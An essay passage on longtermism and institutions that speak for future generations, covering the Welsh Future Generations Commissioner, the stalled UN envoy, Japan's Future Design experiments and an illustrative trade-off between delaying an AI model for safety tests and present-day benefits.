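Greaves and MacAskill discuss our ignorance of distant effects under the name "cluelessness". A late bus may change who meets whom and therefore who exists in 2300, but nobody has any reason to expect this to be for the better or the worse, so it cancels out of the calculation. Other effects don't cancel out. A law that slows down the most careful AI developers might prevent an accident, or it might let a careless rival take the lead, and there is no obvious way to weigh the good reasons on both sides over centuries.

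Extinction is partly an exception, since nothing can undo it. But the value of preventing it still depends on whether the lives that follow would be good.

Other critics object on behalf of people alive now. *Against longtermism* (2020), a blog post responding to the paper, argues that the philosophy would have people ignore whatever happens in the next 100 to 1,000 years. This is unfair to the theory, which counts a living person exactly as much as a future one, but it is close to the truth in practice because future people so heavily outnumber the living.

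The complaint is most convincing where an institution owes something to particular people. A ministry whose software wrongly refused a family's benefit owes that family money. It can't settle the debt by spending the same sum on protecting people in the year 3000, however many there may be. Longtermism is more plausible as a guide to spending money that nobody has a prior claim to, such as a donor's fortune or part of a research budget.

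An institution can reject strong longtermism and still think future people matter to some degree. The public bodies that represent future people rely on this weaker claim.

### The commissioner in Wales

Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner through a 2015 Act. Under *The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2015), the part of the Act that sets up the office, Welsh ministers appoint the Commissioner after consulting a committee of the Welsh parliament. The Commissioner must act as a guardian of future generations' ability to meet their needs and encourage public bodies to take more account of the long term. Public bodies also have their own duties, and *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026) describes a system of well-being goals and objectives overseen by both the Commissioner and the Auditor General.

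The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales can review how a public body takes account of the long term and recommend changes. The body must take reasonable steps to follow a recommendation, unless it has a good reason not to or decides on another course. This is stronger than ordinary advice but much weaker than a veto. According to the Commissioner's website, some commissioners punish breaches of standards, some help people bring court cases, and others promote a principle through advice and recommendations. The Welsh Commissioner's statutory duties put the office in the third group.

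Ten years after the law passed, commissioner Derek Walker said he was "frustrated at progress", and the Wales Audit Office warned that the law had not produced "system-wide change", according to the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*. Public bodies might have paid even less attention to the future without the Act, but we cannot observe what they would have done.

AI is one of the themes that connect the five missions in Walker's strategy for 2023 to 2030, but it is not itself a mission. Knowledge Hub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024) quotes concerns about a shortage of skills, infrastructure and data, and about the nearly one in five people in Wales who lack basic digital skills. It also calls for AI that supports human rights and fairness. On an older page, the Commissioner's office asks what losing perhaps 35% of British jobs to robots, AI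 and computers would mean for people's children and grandchildren. These worries are sensible, but most concern people who are already alive. A body with "future generations" in its name does not necessarily prioritize long-term risks from AI.

### The UN envoy nobody has appointed

In September 2024 world leaders adopted the UN Declaration on Future Generations. Tilbury (2026), formerly Gibraltar's commissioner for future generations, writes in *Future Generations in Global Governance* that it was the first agreement between governments to formally recognise the interests of people not yet born.

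The Declaration's best-known proposal was a Special Envoy for Future Generations. Our Future Agenda's *Declaration on Future Generations*, a summary for the public, lists the appointment as an action to be carried out, but in the official wording the governments only "take note" of the Secretary-General's proposal.

A few weeks after the summit, a senior UN official said the envoy would be appointed "in the coming weeks". In June 2025 the UN's budget committee declined to fund the post. The UN's tracker, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the job description and budget proposal as complete and the appointment as "temporarily on hold", because of reforms and the UN's finances. The School of International Futures' *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait* suggests paying for the envoy with philanthropic money. That could end the delay, but it would give donors some influence over who speaks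 for the unborn and on which subjects. This could create a conflict of interest if, for example, a technology billionaire's foundation funded an envoy who had views on AI.

Jamaica and the Netherlands lead a group of governments that supports the Declaration, and the UN planned a network of officials responsible for future generations across its agencies. The General Assembly is due to review progress in 2028. Work on the Secretary-General's report for that review had a first deadline of 31 March 2026, but an early-2026 version of the UN's *Paragraph 32(c)* still listed that work as "Not started".

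The European Commission has moved faster, adopting a strategy on fairness between generations in March 2026, with a named commissioner and a progress report due in early 2028. Its "Youth Check" screens major proposals for their effects on young people, and the strategy also covers jobs, housing and health care. Much of this serves people who are already alive and can voice their concerns. Because they are easier to consult than people not yet born, a policy meant for future generations can easily end up serving today's young people instead.

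### An experiment with imaginary future people

In Future Design, a method from Japan, some participants in a decision argue as if they belonged to a later generation. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues tested it on students at Kochi University of Technology (*Negotiating with the future*, 2016).

Groups of three played in a sequence, each group standing for one generation. A group had up to ten minutes to choose between two sums and agree on how to share the money. For the first group, Option A paid 3,600 yen and Option B paid 2,700. Choosing A reduced both sums for the next group by 900 yen, while choosing B left them unchanged. The fifth group would therefore get nothing if every group chose A, but each group would get 2,700 yen if all of them chose B.

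In 35 of the 60 groups, one member had instructions to negotiate for the later groups. This person still took a share of the current group's money and so had a financial reason to prefer A.

| | Groups with a representative | Groups without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the sustainable Option B | 21 of 35 (60%) | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| The same, if all three members were generous by temperament | 8 of 14 | 7 of 16 |
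| The same, if at least one was not | 13 of 21 | 0 of 9 |

The last two rows are based on a questionnaire that measured how much participants cared about other people's gains. The representative seems to have made the most difference in groups that weren't already inclined to be generous. Ordinary members changed their minds too. About 54% ended up supporting B in groups with a representative, compared with 28% in the other groups.

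The result is less certain than 60 groups would suggest, because the groups' choices weren't independent. The groups belonged to only 12 sequences, and each could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its sequence had chosen. The pattern is the same across whole sequences, which averaged 3.0 sustainable choices out of five with representatives and 1.4 without. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want. And unlike people who decide on AI policy, the participants could see the "future generation" sitting in the waiting room.

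Later studies have produced mixed results. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, analysed 950 answers to an online survey in Taiwan. Some respondents first had to imagine the lives of future people, and this raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11%, though none of them would have to pay it. Kuo and colleagues also cite a study in Bangladesh that found an effect in the countryside but little in cities, and another in which the method did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

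The Japanese town of Yahaba has tried the method with residents. In interviews six months later, those who had represented the future said they could "grasp the big picture", according to the Japan Economic Foundation's *Future Design*. These accounts are encouraging, but they do not show that the town made better decisions.

An AI company or a ministry could easily copy this, for example by asking one member of its safety committee to argue for people living in 2100. The hardest part of that job, which the game leaves out, is judging how each choice would affect those people. All the players knew that Option A took money from the next group, but a committee deciding on an AI model may not know which choice is worse for people in 2100, so its representative would have to guess.

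### Who checks a guardian of the unborn

People not yet born cannot object to a representative who misrepresents them or elect someone else, as trade union members can. In the Kochi experiment, 10 of the 33 representatives whose final opinion the researchers could classify supported the option that harmed the people they represented, and the later groups could not stop them.

Sincere disagreement is a bigger problem than bad faith. One AI executive can argue that future people need faster progress because it will bring them cures, while another argues that they need a pause because it will keep them safe, and both can claim the support of 20 trillion future people. When someone says that future generations would want something, an institution should therefore ask for the evidence and assumptions behind the claim.

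Living people have to provide the checks on a guardian for future generations. In Wales, elected ministers choose the guardian with input from a parliamentary committee, and the Auditor General examines public bodies. The weakness is that ministers appoint someone whose job includes criticising them. A parliament could instead make the appointment itself, for a fixed term, and require the guardian to publish reasons that others can challenge. It could also restrict the role to interests that people in any century are likely to share. That would include protection from engineered diseases, which hardly anyone in 2100 will welcome, but not decisions about artificial companions, because nobody knows what people will think of them by then. The Welsh Act comes close to this restriction when it refers to the ability to meet needs.

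### When present and future people want different things

Suppose a regulator can delay an AI model for six months of safety tests. Without the delay, the model would help hospitals save 1,000 patients in that time. The case and figures are invented, except for the world population of about 8 billion.

If the tests lower the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 8 million, the delay saves more than 1,000 living people in expectation, so the regulator can justify it without counting future people. Counting 20 trillion future people lowers the cut-off to about 1 in 20 billion. Present and future interests conflict only between these two figures, where the delay harms living people more than it helps them but benefits future people. Nobody can measure such small changes in risk, but the example shows that anyone who thinks advanced AI could plausibly kill everyone within a few decades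 has enough reason to act for the sake of people alive today.

Many measures, such as better controls on AI agents, help both people alive today and people not yet born, so institutions don't have to weigh one group against the other. A right to appeal against automated decisions helps a family now, and the law will also cover children born later. The two groups' interests are more likely to conflict over slow changes that suit people today, such as relying on AI for judgements that the next generation may then never learn to make.

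Even if concern about extinction doesn't make the public care less about present harms, efforts to address the two still compete for money. A government can reduce this competition by choosing carefully who pays. The most popular carbon tax in the Taiwanese survey, the first choice of 35% of respondents, came with tax cuts and rebates that would have raised the incomes of the poorest fifth by 7.5%. Similarly, a fee on AI developers could fund tests of advanced models without taking money from the budget for investigating discrimination.
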